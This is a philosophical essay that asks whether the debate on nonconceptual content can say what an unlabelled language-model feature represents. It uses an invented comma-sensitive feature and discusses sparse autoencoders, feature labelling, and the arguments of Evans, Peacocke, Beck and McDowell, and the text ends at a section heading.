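# Nonconceptual content and neural network features that match no human concept

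## Features, concepts and content: the terms of the question

Nonconceptual content is content that a mental state can have even if whoever is in that state lacks the concepts needed to specify it. Gareth Evans introduced the notion into analytic philosophy in 1982, and the debate since then has mostly been about perception, especially whether a perceiver must have a concept for everything she perceives. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the insides of artificial neural networks, face a related problem. Some of the units they find distinguish inputs finely and reliably, yet nobody can say what the inputs that such a unit groups together have in common. The philosophical debate bears on whether such a unit represents anything definite.

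### An invented feature

A language model is a network that reads text from left to right and predicts the next word. One such model might contain a feature F that responds only to some commas. F and its numbers are invented for illustration. The table gives F's activation, the strength of its response on a scale from 0 to 10, at the comma in each of twelve sentences.

| Sentence | Activation of F at the comma |
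|---|---|
| After lunch, we walked to the harbour. | 8.2 |
| After supper, we walked to the harbour. | 0.1 |
| He packed socks, maps and a torch. | 7.4 |
| She bought pears, plums and a melon. | 0.0 |
| If it rains, the match is off. | 6.9 |
| If it snows, the school will close. | 0.2 |
| It was cold, but nobody complained. | 7.7 |
| It was late, so nobody called. | 0.0 |
| In 1987, the mill burned down. | 5.8 |
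| No, the train has already left. | 3.1 |
| Yes, the shop is open today. | 0.0 |
| Tom, please shut the gate. | 0.3 |

The two sentences about the harbour differ by one word, but F scores about 8 in one and about 0 in the other. Only the words before a comma can affect the score, because the model has not yet processed the rest. If F marked the comma after an opening phrase, "After supper" should score high, but it does not. The sentence about pears counts against the guess that F marks lists, and "It was late" counts against the guess that it marks a join between two clauses. Someone could write a rule that fits all twelve sentences. Suppose, though, that people have tried hundreds more sentences, and that every rule they propose fails on the next batch.

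If we set F's activation to zero throughout and run the model again, the average probability it gives the correct next word falls from 30 to 24 per cent at the commas where F had been active. Its other predictions don't change. The model's performance depends on F, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as noise.

Real networks have features for punctuation. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) maps a cluster of them, including features for sentence endings, dashes and list markers, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes one for apostrophes. Unlike F, those features have labels that people understand.

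### What a feature is

A network turns each word of its input into a list of numbers at each layer. These numbers are called activations, and each list is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in that space, treated as a unit that responds to some property of the input.

Researchers often use "feature" more loosely than this, and sometimes more strictly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things called features, and finds only that researchers can intervene on all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word for any representation that corresponds to a "human-interpretable concept". Taken strictly, that would exclude F and settle by definition a question that needs an argument. But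 Barez, Wu and colleagues also say that concepts "need not admit a natural human description", which would allow F to count as a feature. The plain definition of a feature as a neuron or a direction, whatever it goes with, leaves the question open.

Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things that have no apparent connection. The usual explanation is that a network can hold more features than it has neurons if the directions of those features overlap.

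Researchers therefore look for directions, and their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In symbols:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the model's activation at one word, b is a fixed bias, each d is a learned direction, and each z is the strength of that direction at that word. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give two ways to make the sum sparse. Training can minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Alternatively, the autoencoder can keep only the K largest strengths. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an autoencoder with 34 million units for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which about 100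 units are active at a time.

F is one of the directions in such a sum. Its score of 8.2 after "lunch" is the rescaled strength, z, of that direction, and removing F means deleting its term. No term in the equation represents meaning. Training favours directions that can rebuild the activations using few terms, whether or not anyone can name what those directions respond to. Chalmers therefore allows for features that carry information useful to the network but hard for people to interpret.

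### How a feature gets its label

The labeler is the person or model that describes what a feature responds to. There are too many features for people to read through, so the labeler is now usually a language model. It receives texts on which the feature is most active. *FADE* (2025), for example, puts brackets around the active words in its prompt, marks stronger activations with an extra bracket, and instructs the model to describe what those words share, "ignoring broader sentence context unless absolutely necessary". The labeler returns a phrase such as "references to salt in various contexts", one of the labels that *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) samples.

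A model then tests the label by using it alone to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. The label's score is the agreement between these predictions and the true activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the 40 strongest examples for each feature and scored each label on 100 texts, half of them with the feature active. Labelling 540 features cost about $50, of which $45 went on scoring.

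A label's score depends heavily on the choice of test, as F shows. A labeler given F's 40 strongest examples sees 40 commas and writes "commas". Suppose that one in twenty tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) is a comma, and that F is active on half of all commas. On a test with 50 active tokens and 50 random inactive ones, the label "commas" scores about 99 per cent, because it gets every active token right and perhaps one inactive comma wrong. If the 50 inactive tokens are all commas instead, the same label scores 50 per cent, which is chance level.

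Some researchers do include near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions on random inactive examples and on harder ones, where the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. Other procedures would miss the problem with F. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows a model ten examples that strongly activate a feature and has it answer 0 if no reusable rule covers at least six of them. This is a sensible way to record a failure, but F would not get a 0. It would be recorded as a fully explained surface pattern, because "comma" covers all ten examples.

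A feature counts as unlabelled if it discriminates reliably but fits no word or concept the labeler has. The label "commas" does not fit feature F, because F responds only to certain commas and the label does not distinguish them from the rest.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from well-known interpretability papers that use the word both for parts of the network, joined by weights, and for things in the picture, such as a dog's head. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that carries a content, from the content, which is what that state represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that the two need separate research, because one can know exactly which direction in a network does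 some job and still not know whether it represents cats or merely cat-shaped things.

We know F's direction, its activation at any comma we test, and the effect of deleting it. These facts fully describe F as a vehicle, but they don't settle what its content is.

Crane explains in *The nonconceptual content of experience* that a state has content when it represents the world as being a certain way. The conditions under which it represents the world correctly, its accuracy conditions, give its content and allow for mistakes. Suppose F represented that a list has begun. Its activation at the socks would be accurate, and its activation after "After lunch" would be an error. If F represented something else, different activations would be errors. So whoever states F's content has to say which of its activations would be errors. A complete record of F's activations does not do this, since it would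 include the errors without marking them as errors.

### What it takes to have a concept

A concept is a constituent of thought that can be used in many thoughts. Crane argues that thoughts have such constituents because inference depends on them. Someone who believes that brie is a cheese, that cheddar is a cheese and that brie is not cheddar is disposed to believe that there are at least two cheeses. (Crane's example uses letters instead of cheeses.) The inference works only if the beliefs share a constituent, the concept of cheese.

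Accounts differ on how much it takes to possess a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) sets out a range. On the most minimal view, a thinker has the concept of a chanterelle if she can tell chanterelles from other things. A richer view requires that she appreciate the grounds on which one might judge something to be a chanterelle. The most demanding view requires that she be able to justify the judgment and defend it. (The mushroom is again only an illustration.)

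The choice greatly affects what we say about F. Call the commas on which F is active F-commas. A network that contains F can tell F-commas from other commas, so on the minimal view the network already has the concept of an F-comma, and the people studying it do not. On the demanding view the network almost certainly lacks the concept, because nothing about F suggests that the network can defend a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that if discrimination is enough for a concept, any evidence that animals and infants represent the world is also evidence that they represent it conceptually.

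### The conceptual constraint, and who lacks the concept

Many philosophers accept a rule about how to report what someone thinks, called the conceptual constraint. Under this rule, a specification of a state's content may use only concepts that the bearer possesses. The bearer is the perceiver, animal or network whose internal state is said to have content. If a man believes that his car is in the driveway, it would be wrong to give the content of his belief in the vocabulary of particle physics, even if the physics described the same state of affairs, because he does not think of it that way.

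Two ideas support the rule. The first is that a specification should be faithful to how the bearer apprehends the world, and the second is that this apprehension depends on the bearer's concepts. Defenders of nonconceptual content generally accept the first and reject the second. They hold that a creature can represent the world in ways it has no concepts for, so the theorist may, and sometimes must, use concepts that the creature lacks.

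Crane defines a state as having nonconceptual content if its bearer can be in that state without possessing the concepts that properly characterise the content. His simplest illustration is a tree whose 70 rings carry the information that it is 70 years old, although the tree has no concept of a year. Some philosophers deny that this sort of information is content, and Crane's case does not depend on the example.

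In the cases so far, the theorist has the concept that the bearer lacks. Crane's comparison of a scientist and a child who both look at a cathode ray tube helps to show the other possibilities. The table sorts cases by whether the bearer has the concept that would specify the content and whether the labeler has it.

| | Labeler has the concept | Labeler lacks the concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Bearer has the concept** | One scientist reports what another scientist sees | The child reports what the scientist sees |
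| **Bearer lacks the concept** | The scientist reports what the child sees. The classical debate belongs here | Neither side has the concept |

The classical debate concerns bearers who lack a concept that the theorist has. Evans's viewer can see more shades than she has colour concepts, but someone with a colour chart has the concepts she lacks. The edge-detecting stages in David Marr's theory of vision lack the mathematical concepts that the theorist uses to describe them. With an unlabelled feature, by contrast, the labeler lacks the concept. F goes in the upper cell of the right-hand column on the minimal view of what it takes to possess a concept, and in the lower cell on the demanding view. It stays in the right-hand column on any view of what the network possesses.

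This limits what anyone can borrow from the older arguments. In the classical cases, the theorist can state the content, and the dispute is over whether it can belong to a subject who lacks the concepts used to state it. Lifting the conceptual constraint lets the theorist use her own concepts, but she has none that fit F. Even if the arguments for nonconceptual content fully succeeded, they would show only that F could have a content although the network has no concepts. They would leave open whether F could have a content that no labeler can specify.

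### Three readings of "no human concept equivalent"

When people say that a feature has no equivalent among human concepts, they may mean only that no single word fits it. Such gaps are common between human languages. Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Xeno-Interpretability*, but an English speaker can simply say "light blue". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words for the concepts that machines have and people lack, which seems about right for a gap of this size. F is a harder case, since nobody has found even a phrase that a new word could abbreviate.

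A stronger claim is that the feature has no short description. There are 4,096 ways to sort twelve commas into active and inactive, and about 10³⁰¹ ways to sort a thousand. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one can write at most about 10⁹⁴ descriptions of twenty words, most of them gibberish, so almost every way of sorting a thousand commas has no twenty-word description. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that a network with N possible internal states has 2ᴺ possible properties of those states, far more than any practical set of descriptions could cover. But a trained network uses very few of the possible sortings, and since language models learn from text that people wrote, the ones they use probably tend to match distinctions people already draw. The arithmetic shows that features like F are possible but gives little indication of how many there are.

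The strongest claim is that some properties of a network's states have no description. Pierucci and colleagues argue for this in an idealised case. If activations could take infinitely many values, the possible properties would be uncountable, but finite descriptions are countable, so some properties would have no description. They add that real networks store numbers with finite precision. In a real network, one could in principle describe any property by listing every state in which it holds, so the only obstacle would be the length of the list.

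Even so, the strongest claim survives in another form. Even a complete list of F-commas gives only F's activations, not which of them would be errors, so it does not state a content. A pointer such as "whatever this direction responds to" does not state one either, because it identifies the vehicle. Pierucci and colleagues call this kind of pointing designation and distinguish it from interpretation. Alien content is content that cannot be stated in any human language, even by a complex expression. Chalmers suggests that interpreters may need new notation for propositions that neither our language nor the system's own can express. The story of F does not show that its content is alien, because we would also expect hundreds of failed guesses if F had an adequate description two pages long.

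All this assumes that F has a content to describe, which is open to doubt. Content is determinate if there is a fact about which of several rival specifications is right. Two long rules might give the same result for every comma anyone has checked but differ on which activations of F are errors. Is there a fact about which rule gives F's content? If there is, can anything fix that content without relying on the labeler's concepts?

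## The case that content can outrun concepts

Nonconceptualists hold that a creature can represent the world more finely than its concepts allow, or in a form that concepts lack. If they are right, a network's features could have content even if the network has no concepts. But their arguments start from human and animal perception, and several depend on facts about conscious experience that may have no counterpart in a network.

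### Shades of colour

Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops his point with two colour chips in very similar shades, red27 and red29. Someone with no special knowledge of colour looks at the chips and sees that they differ. She judges correctly that both are red, but she has no concept of either shade. The argument has four steps:

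1. Her experience represents the first chip as having a specific shade, red27. If the chip were really red29, the experience would be inaccurate.
2. A correct specification of her experience therefore has to mention red27, because "red" fits both chips.
3. She does not possess the concept red27.
4. A correct specification of her experience therefore uses a concept she lacks, so the experience has nonconceptual content.

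Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, compare the eleven or so basic colour terms of English with the millions of shades people can discriminate. They also report Michael Tye's argument that human memory could not store a separate entry for each shade. Tye could not, for example, go into a paint shop and pick out red29 from a chart of reds.

Critics mostly attack the third step. John McDowell replies that the viewer can think of the shade as "that shade" while she looks at it. Laurence and Margolis object that her visual state might already consist of very fine colour concepts, which she replaces with a coarser one when she judges that the chip is red. They say the argument wrongly assumes that whatever comes before a judgment is free of concepts. This objection works if being able to discriminate a shade is enough to have a concept of it. It is weaker if a concept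 has to be available for many different thoughts, since a viewer who cannot recognise red27 a minute later can use it in few thoughts.

### Analog content

Another argument concerns the form of perception. Fred Dretske distinguished two ways a representation can carry a piece of information, for example that a tomato is ripe. It carries this in digital form if it carries no other information about the tomato, except what follows from its being ripe. Otherwise, it carries it in analog form. The sentence "The tomato is ripe" is digital, while a colour photograph is analog, because it cannot show that the tomato is ripe without also showing a shape and a particular shade. Nonconceptualists liken perception to the photograph and belief to the sentence. Laurence and Margolis report a reply from Jeff Speaks, who thinks a very complicated proposition could hold all the detail of an experience. If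 so, the amount of detail does not show that perception has a different kind of content from belief.

Christopher Peacocke's example of seen distance is harder to answer in this way. You see a door as a definite distance away, but not as a number of feet or metres away. A proposition that gives the distance in metres uses a unit that plays no part in how the door looks, and a longer proposition would not remove the unit.

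In *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, Jacob Beck (2023) connects the form of perceptual content with the form of its vehicle. He starts from Peacocke's observation that we can recognise three strokes on a page at a glance but not 29, and focuses on how this ability changes as the number of strokes grows. Above three it declines gradually, and Beck calls contents with this pattern analog. He calls contents digital if recognition stays equally good or changes abruptly.

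Many gradual declines follow Weber's law, under which how easily two magnitudes can be told apart depends on their ratio. A 4-inch line and a 5-inch line are as easy to tell apart as a 40-inch line and a 50-inch line. Beck explains this by proposing that the brain represents length by another magnitude, such as the firing rate of neurons. Suppose a 40-inch line usually produces a rate of 40 hertz but sometimes 39 or 41. The brain will then confuse 40 inches with 39 far more often than with 20. If the brain used binary digits instead, noise would turn 40 (101000) into 32 (100000) more easily than into 39 (100111), because it would have to flip only one digit rather than four. Beck concludes that perception has analog contents because it has analog vehicles.

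### Peacocke's scenarios

If the content of an experience is not made of concepts, we need another way to specify it. Peacocke proposed one in *Scenarios, concepts and perception* (2009), a chapter first printed in 1992. He specifies the content by the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that would make the experience correct.

The construction begins with a point in the perceiver's body, such as the centre of the chest, and three axes through it. These give a distance and direction for every point that the perceiver can just distinguish from its neighbours. At each point we record whether there is a surface and, if so, its texture, orientation, solidity, hue, saturation and brightness. A complete record describes one way of filling the space, which Peacocke calls a scenario.

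Nobody's eyesight is perfectly sharp, so a single scenario would be too precise. The content is a set of scenarios, S, containing every way of filling the space that is consistent with the experience being accurate. Finally, we assign S to a place and a time. The experience is accurate if and only if S contains the way surfaces actually fill the space around the perceiver at that place and time.

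Sharper eyesight makes S smaller, and taking off one's glasses makes it larger. Beck uses the same device for number. The content of a glimpse of seven strokes might include scenarios with five to nine strokes, and the content of a glimpse of 27 might include scenarios with 20 to 34. The set widens as the number grows, as Weber's law predicts.

The theorist needs the concepts of hue and saturation to write this down, but the perceiver does not. The account also handles fine shades and distances without units. But it cannot distinguish a tilted square's looking like a tilted square from its looking like an upright diamond when it is turned by 45 degrees, because surfaces fill the space in the same way in both cases. Peacocke therefore added another layer of nonconceptual content, in which the experience represents properties such as symmetry about the sides or about the angles.

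### Learners, infants and animals

In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (2001), Peacocke argues that experience helps explain how people acquire concepts. Someone who hears a clarinet might think "That's beautiful" about its timbre before she has the general concept of timbre. Hearing the timbre helps her learn the concept. If she needed the concept to hear the timbre, the explanation would be circular. Even if she heard the sound through simpler concepts, we would still have to explain how she acquired those. Adina Roskies argues that without nonconceptual perception we would have to treat too many of our concepts as innate.

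Peacocke came to think that the best reason to believe in nonconceptual content is the perception of infants and animals. In one experiment, Renée Baillargeon showed infants of about four months a screen that swung through 180 degrees until they lost interest. She then put an object behind the screen. When the screen seemed to pass through the place where the object stood, the infants became interested again, which suggests that they represented the hidden object as still there. If infants have no concept of an object, this representation is nonconceptual. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, however, concludes that the infants already have a simple concept of an object.

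Laurence and Margolis find a similar gap in the argument from animals. A dog may lack the concept of a mobile phone and see one much as we do, but it might still have concepts of silver, shiny and rectangular things. The argument needs some test for whether a creature has any concepts at all.

### Recombination as a test for concepts

Evans proposed such a test, called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full must also be able to think that the kettle is full. She can combine her idea of the kettle with any property she can think of, and her idea of fullness with any object she can think of. An infant's grasp of objects may fail this test if the infant can use it only to track things in view.

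Beck explains why the test bears on content. Following Richard Heck, he treats contents as abstract objects that theorists choose to match the structure of an ability, much as we use fractions to measure temperatures but whole numbers to number basketball players. Contents structured like sentences suit thoughts because thoughts recombine as words do, but abilities that do not recombine need a different kind of content.

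In 2012 Beck argued that the states many animals use to represent number do not recombine in this way. Pigeons have analog magnitude states, which are rough internal measures of quantities such as size or amount. Suppose a pigeon can treat 38 seeds as fewer than 50, and 40 as fewer than 50, but cannot treat 38 as fewer than 40 because they are too close. If it had the concepts of 38, 40 and being fewer, it should be able to combine them to think that 38 is fewer than 40. Because it cannot, Beck concludes that these states are nonconceptual.

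Gray (2014), in *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, replies that the pigeon may have concepts such as "38ish", "40ish" and "50ish", though not concepts of exact numbers. On the version Gray favours, 38ish is less than 50ish but not less than 40ish, because the amounts are too spread out. A pigeon that does not rank 38 below 40 would then be applying its own concepts correctly, and its states could satisfy the generality constraint.

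### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

Heck pointed out in 2000 that these arguments might show only that someone can have an experience without possessing the concepts that specify it. This is a claim about what it takes to be in a mental state, and it seems compatible with the view that experiences and beliefs have the same kind of content, such as a set of possible worlds, but only beliefs require the believer to have the concepts. Heck called this the state view. On the content view, experiences and beliefs have different kinds of content.

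José Luis Bermúdez doubts that the state view can stand alone. If experiences and beliefs have the same kind of content, something else must explain why only beliefs require concepts. Their different roles in the mind would explain this only if we could say why one role requires concepts and the other does not. The fact that experiences feel like something does not explain it either, since it is unclear why a state that lacks feeling should need concepts. A difference in content would explain it. Josefa Toribio reaches the same conclusion from the principle that a specification of content must be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world. A creature without conceptual capacities does not apprehend the world through concepts, so we cannot faithfully attribute conceptual content to it.

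Bermúdez's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a defender of the state view could still find another explanation. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* questions the focus on possessing concepts. You must have an address to open a German bank account, but we learn little from this about what a bank account is. Similarly, we learn more about a state from whether its subject uses concepts in it than from whether she has them.

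The dispute affects what a labeler should look for. If only the state view is true, an unlabelled feature might have content that a sentence could express for anyone with the right concept. If the content view is true, the feature's content might be more like a set of scenarios, and a phrase would be the wrong kind of thing to look for.

### Content without any concepts

According to the autonomy thesis, a creature can have nonconceptual content without having any concepts. Peacocke rejected it in 1992. He argued that to represent places in an objective world, a creature must be able to recognise a place when it returns there, and so must keep track of its own position. He thought this required at least a rudimentary concept of oneself. Bermúdez replied that a creature could represent its own position nonconceptually too. Peacocke was not persuaded at first but accepted the thesis in 2002.

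This removes an obstacle to content in systems without concepts, but the two philosophers were thinking of creatures that move around. A language model has no position to keep track of, so their agreement about animals does not settle whether it can have content without concepts.

Evans also accepted the thesis, with a condition that bears on networks. Bermúdez and Macpherson explain in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* that, for him, an organism must do more than tell stimuli apart. Its hearing represents the direction of a sound only if the direction affects its behaviour in a useful way, as when a rat swims towards the place a sound came from. Evans did not require consciousness, and he held that people with blindsight have states with content that are not experiences. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but do much better than chance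 when they have to guess what is there.

### Which arguments carry over to networks

Arguments from how things look or sound do not carry over to networks, because nobody has shown that things look or sound any way to one. This excludes the argument from seen distance, the argument from experiences we share with animals, and Crane's argument from the waterfall illusion. After people watch falling water, a stationary object seems to them both to move and not to move. Crane argued that no conceptual content could be contradictory in this way.

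The argument from colour does not depend on experience, so we can apply it to a network by replacing the viewer with the network, the chips with two commas and the experience with a feature's activation. The difficulty is in the first step, which says when the state would be inaccurate. In the colour case, we already know that the viewer's state represents colour, and a chart gives every shade a place, so we can say that an experience of red27 is wrong about a chip that is red29. Feature F distinguishes the comma after "After lunch" from the comma after "After supper", but we have no chart of commas to help us say when its activation would be inaccurate. If a feature has content, fine discrimination can show that this content is finer than the network's concepts, but it does not show that the feature has content.

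Some features also have an analog format. A network's activations are magnitudes, and some vary with magnitudes outside the network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how a network could have a direction for furriness, with furrier things further along it. They also cite research that found features for longitude and latitude in the language model Llama-2. One could apply Beck's test for perception to such a feature by checking whether noise makes the network confuse nearby longitudes more often than distant ones. F is a weaker candidate for analog format, since no known quantity rises with its activation. Its activation drops from 8.2 to 0.1 when "supper" replaces "lunch", which looks more like the sharp border that people hear between "da" and "ta", even though the underlying timing varies continuously. Beck classes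 that kind of perception as digital.

Subpersonal states, which belong to a part of a mind and not to the whole person, are the closest match to F. Linguists credit speakers with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that most speakers could not state. In Marr's theory, early vision represents zero-crossings, mathematical marks of abrupt changes in brightness. Because these states are largely cut off from a person's beliefs and reasoning, philosophers think their content does not depend on that person's concepts. F seems fairly isolated too, since deleting it changes the model's predictions only at certain commas.

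McDowell and John Searle hold that talk of subpersonal content is not literally true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this view conflicts with the practice of cognitive scientists and with several philosophical accounts of representation. That practice is good evidence for subpersonal content in Marr's case, because his theory explains what registering a zero-crossing contributes to vision, but nobody has a comparable theory of F. Scenarios describe the space around a perceiver, so they fit neither F nor tacit knowledge of grammar, which is probably the nearest human counterpart to a feature that responds to commas.

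### Whether features are the network's own concepts

Perhaps the network's features are its concepts. Beckmann and Queloz argue that features function much like concepts. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across many descriptions, several languages and pictures. It reaches its highest activations only when the bridge is present. When researchers amplified it, the model steered every conversation to the bridge, including one about the most fattening food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz call the ability to connect different appearances of one thing "conceptual understanding". They expect that some features will match no human concept.

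F would pass only part of this test. Deleting it changes the model's predictions, so it has effects. But researchers can't check whether F responds only to the right things, because they don't know what those things are.

The generality constraint requires more than a feature that connects many appearances of one thing. Features can combine by adding their directions, as when a description of the Matterhorn activates features for height, symmetry and peaks together. But a sum does not record which property belongs to which thing. "The tall man met the short woman" and "The short man met the tall woman" might activate the same four features, and a thinker has to tell them apart. A language model is not limited to one sum, since it keeps a separate list of activations for each word and has attention heads, which move information between words. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that some heads might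 specialise in linking properties to objects. If so, a network could recombine some of its features, but we would have to check this feature by feature.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes two kinds of computation. A content-specific computation is reliable only because of the particular contents involved. For example, the step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" doesn't help us infer anything about parrots. Other computations work in the same way for any content. From "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" we can infer that Abe flies, and the same pattern works for meerkats. For Shea, concepts are useful because the same concept can take part in both kinds of computation. This suggests checking whether a network feature can do so too.

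Shea thinks that most steps in an ordinary trained network are content-specific. In a network that classifies images, for instance, particular arrangements of edges lead to particular shapes. He notes that some components of language models work more generally, such as those that track which words refer to the same thing. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, and a current one can easily complete the argument about Abe with an invented animal. This is evidence that it can reason generally about what words express, but not that it can reason with every feature inside it.

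Everything we know about F fits a content-specific role. It responds to certain commas and improves the prediction of the next word. To count as a concept by Shea's standard, F would also have to be available for other uses. For example, the network might be able to determine whether two commas in a passage are both F-commas and use the result in further inferences. If F had no such uses, it would be closer to Marr's zero-crossings than to a concept of the network's own.

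### What follows for F

For a nonconceptualist, F could have content whether or not the network has the concept of an F-comma. F meets something like Evans's condition on behaviour, since the network predicts the next word better with F than without. We can model F's content on Peacocke's scenarios. Let C be the set of contexts in which a comma should activate F. If F activates on the comma after "After lunch", the activation is accurate if that context belongs to C and an error if it does not. There need not be a phrase that describes exactly the contexts in C, just as no phrase describes exactly the set of scenarios for a glance at a crowded street.

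But many sets would serve as C. One includes "No, the train has already left", where F's activation is 3.1. Another leaves that sentence out, so the activation there would be an error. Peacocke could narrow his sets because he knew that vision represents the surfaces around the perceiver, and he had concepts for the properties of those surfaces. To choose between the candidates for C, we would first need to know what kind of fact F represents about a text.

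## The case that content needs a concept to state it

To choose one set of contexts for C, and so to say which of F's activations are errors, someone would need a concept of what those contexts share. Some philosophers think that any state represents something definite only if a concept captures what it represents. John McDowell argues that the perceiver must have the concept. Stephen Stich and Donald Davidson ask what follows when we cannot state an animal's thoughts in our own concepts. F is like these animals in that its labeler lacks the right concept. But if McDowell is right, F would have no content however many concepts the labeler had.

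### "That shade"

McDowell replies to the argument from colour by saying that the viewer can think of red27 as "that shade" while she looks at the chip. This is a demonstrative concept, which a thinker expresses by pointing at a sample. The sample fixes the shade, so the concept is exactly as fine-grained as what she sees. If she then judges only that the chip is red, she moves from a more specific conceptual content to a less specific one, not to a different kind of content.

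Peacocke objected that "that shade" includes the general concept of a shade, which a perceiver might lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*, McDowell then changed the wording to "is coloured thus", although "coloured" is a general term too.

A harder problem is how long the concept lasts. If a concept is something a person can use in many thoughts, the viewer should still be able to think about the shade once the chip has gone. McDowell accepts this and describes the ability behind "that shade" as an ability to recognise the shade. Under what Sean Kelly calls the re-identification condition, a person has the concept of a shade only if she can recognise it when she sees it again. People often fail to meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Diana Raffman's discussion of evidence that memory for shades is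 coarser than discrimination. Someone who can see that red27 and red29 differ when they are side by side may be unable to tell, a moment after red27 is out of sight, whether the next chip matches it. By Kelly's condition, she saw the shade without having a concept of it.

Bill Brewer responds by revising the condition. Philippe Chuard examines several versions and argues that a thinker can have a demonstrative concept without meeting any of them. His argument has some force, because even a concept that lasts only while the chip is present can be used in several thoughts. The viewer can think that this shade is darker than the one beside it, and that it would suit the kitchen. But the more Brewer and Chuard relax the condition, the less a demonstrative concept adds to simply seeing the shade, and nonconceptualists already accept that the viewer sees it.

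### Whether the experience comes first

Heck raised a different objection, the priority argument. The viewer can think "that shade" because she sees the shade. Her experience helps explain how she comes to have the concept, so she cannot need the concept to have the experience. Joseph Levine adds that she must see the shade first to know what she is pointing out.

Brewer answers that Heck is wrong to look for a causal explanation, in which the experience would have to come before the concept. On Brewer's view, to experience the shade just is to entertain a content that includes the concept "that shade", so neither comes first. This describes what an experience consists of, but it doesn't explain how someone acquires a demonstrative concept that she lacked a moment earlier. Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, looks for that explanation in how attention works, and argues that nonconceptual content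 is what enables people to form new demonstrative concepts. If she is right, McDowell's reply depends on nonconceptual content, which he introduced the reply to avoid.

Heck also considers someone who hallucinates a shade that exists nowhere in nature and that she has never experienced before. Her experience has a definite content, but without a sample, nothing fixes what "that shade" refers to. John Bengson, Enrico Grube and Daniel Korman have defended conceptualism against this case. A conceptualist could say that the concept refers to a colour property, which can exist without any coloured object. But the viewer would still need some way to single out that property, and the obvious candidate is her experience.

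Kelly doubts that a demonstrative captures everything in an experience, even when a sample is present. A wall partly in sunlight looks the same colour all over, yet the bright part and the shaded part look different. "That colour" refers to one colour in both places, so it does not capture the difference. Peacocke, himself a nonconceptualist, thinks concepts of illumination could.

All these exchanges concern a defence of McDowell's view that a viewer needs a concept for a shade to see it. Annalisa Coliva and Bermúdez point out that even if the viewer always had such a concept, it would not follow that she needs it to see the shade. McDowell has to argue separately that she does.

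### Perception as a reason for belief

McDowell starts from the fact that experience justifies belief. If you see steam coming from a kettle, you have a reason to believe that the water is hot. A knock on the head might cause the same belief, but it would not be a reason for it. McDowell holds that one state can be a reason for another only if both have conceptual content, because rational relations, such as one thing following from another, hold only between conceptual states. He concludes that experiences must have conceptual content, since they give us reasons for belief.

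Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, argues that nonconceptual content can be developed to escape this objection. One strategy is to say that a content can support a belief, or be consistent with it, without being made of concepts. Peacocke's scenarios, which are ways of filling the space around you, show how this could work. Suppose all the scenarios that fit your experience have a door in front of you. If the experience is accurate, the belief that there is a door in front of you must be true. The content of the experience is the set of those scenarios, which are arrangements of surfaces and contain no concepts.

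Brewer objects that such accounts don't explain how the perceiver appreciates that the content supports her belief, which she must do for the experience to be a reason for her. He thinks conceptual content makes this easy to explain, because grasping a concept includes grasping what follows from applying it. Peacocke answers that part of having the concept of a square is being disposed to apply it when something looks square in a certain nonconceptual way. Someone who has the concept can then ask whether the thing's looking that way is a reason to call it a square. This lets the perceiver appreciate her reason, but only because she has the concept of a square, so Peacocke and Brewer agree that a creature with no concepts could not appreciate such a reason.

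Even if McDowell's argument succeeds, it covers only states that give someone reasons. F is a step in a computation and does not give the network a reason for a belief in any ordinary sense. McDowell says such subpersonal states have only "as if" content. Describing the early stages of vision as if they represented edges helps explain how people come to see edges, but on his view only the person literally represents anything. This view needs the further premise that nothing has content unless it can take part in reasoning, which believers in subpersonal content deny.

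"As if" talk would also be hard to apply to F. A theorist can describe part of the visual system as if it represented edges, but nobody knows what to put in place of "edges" for F.

### What the dog believes

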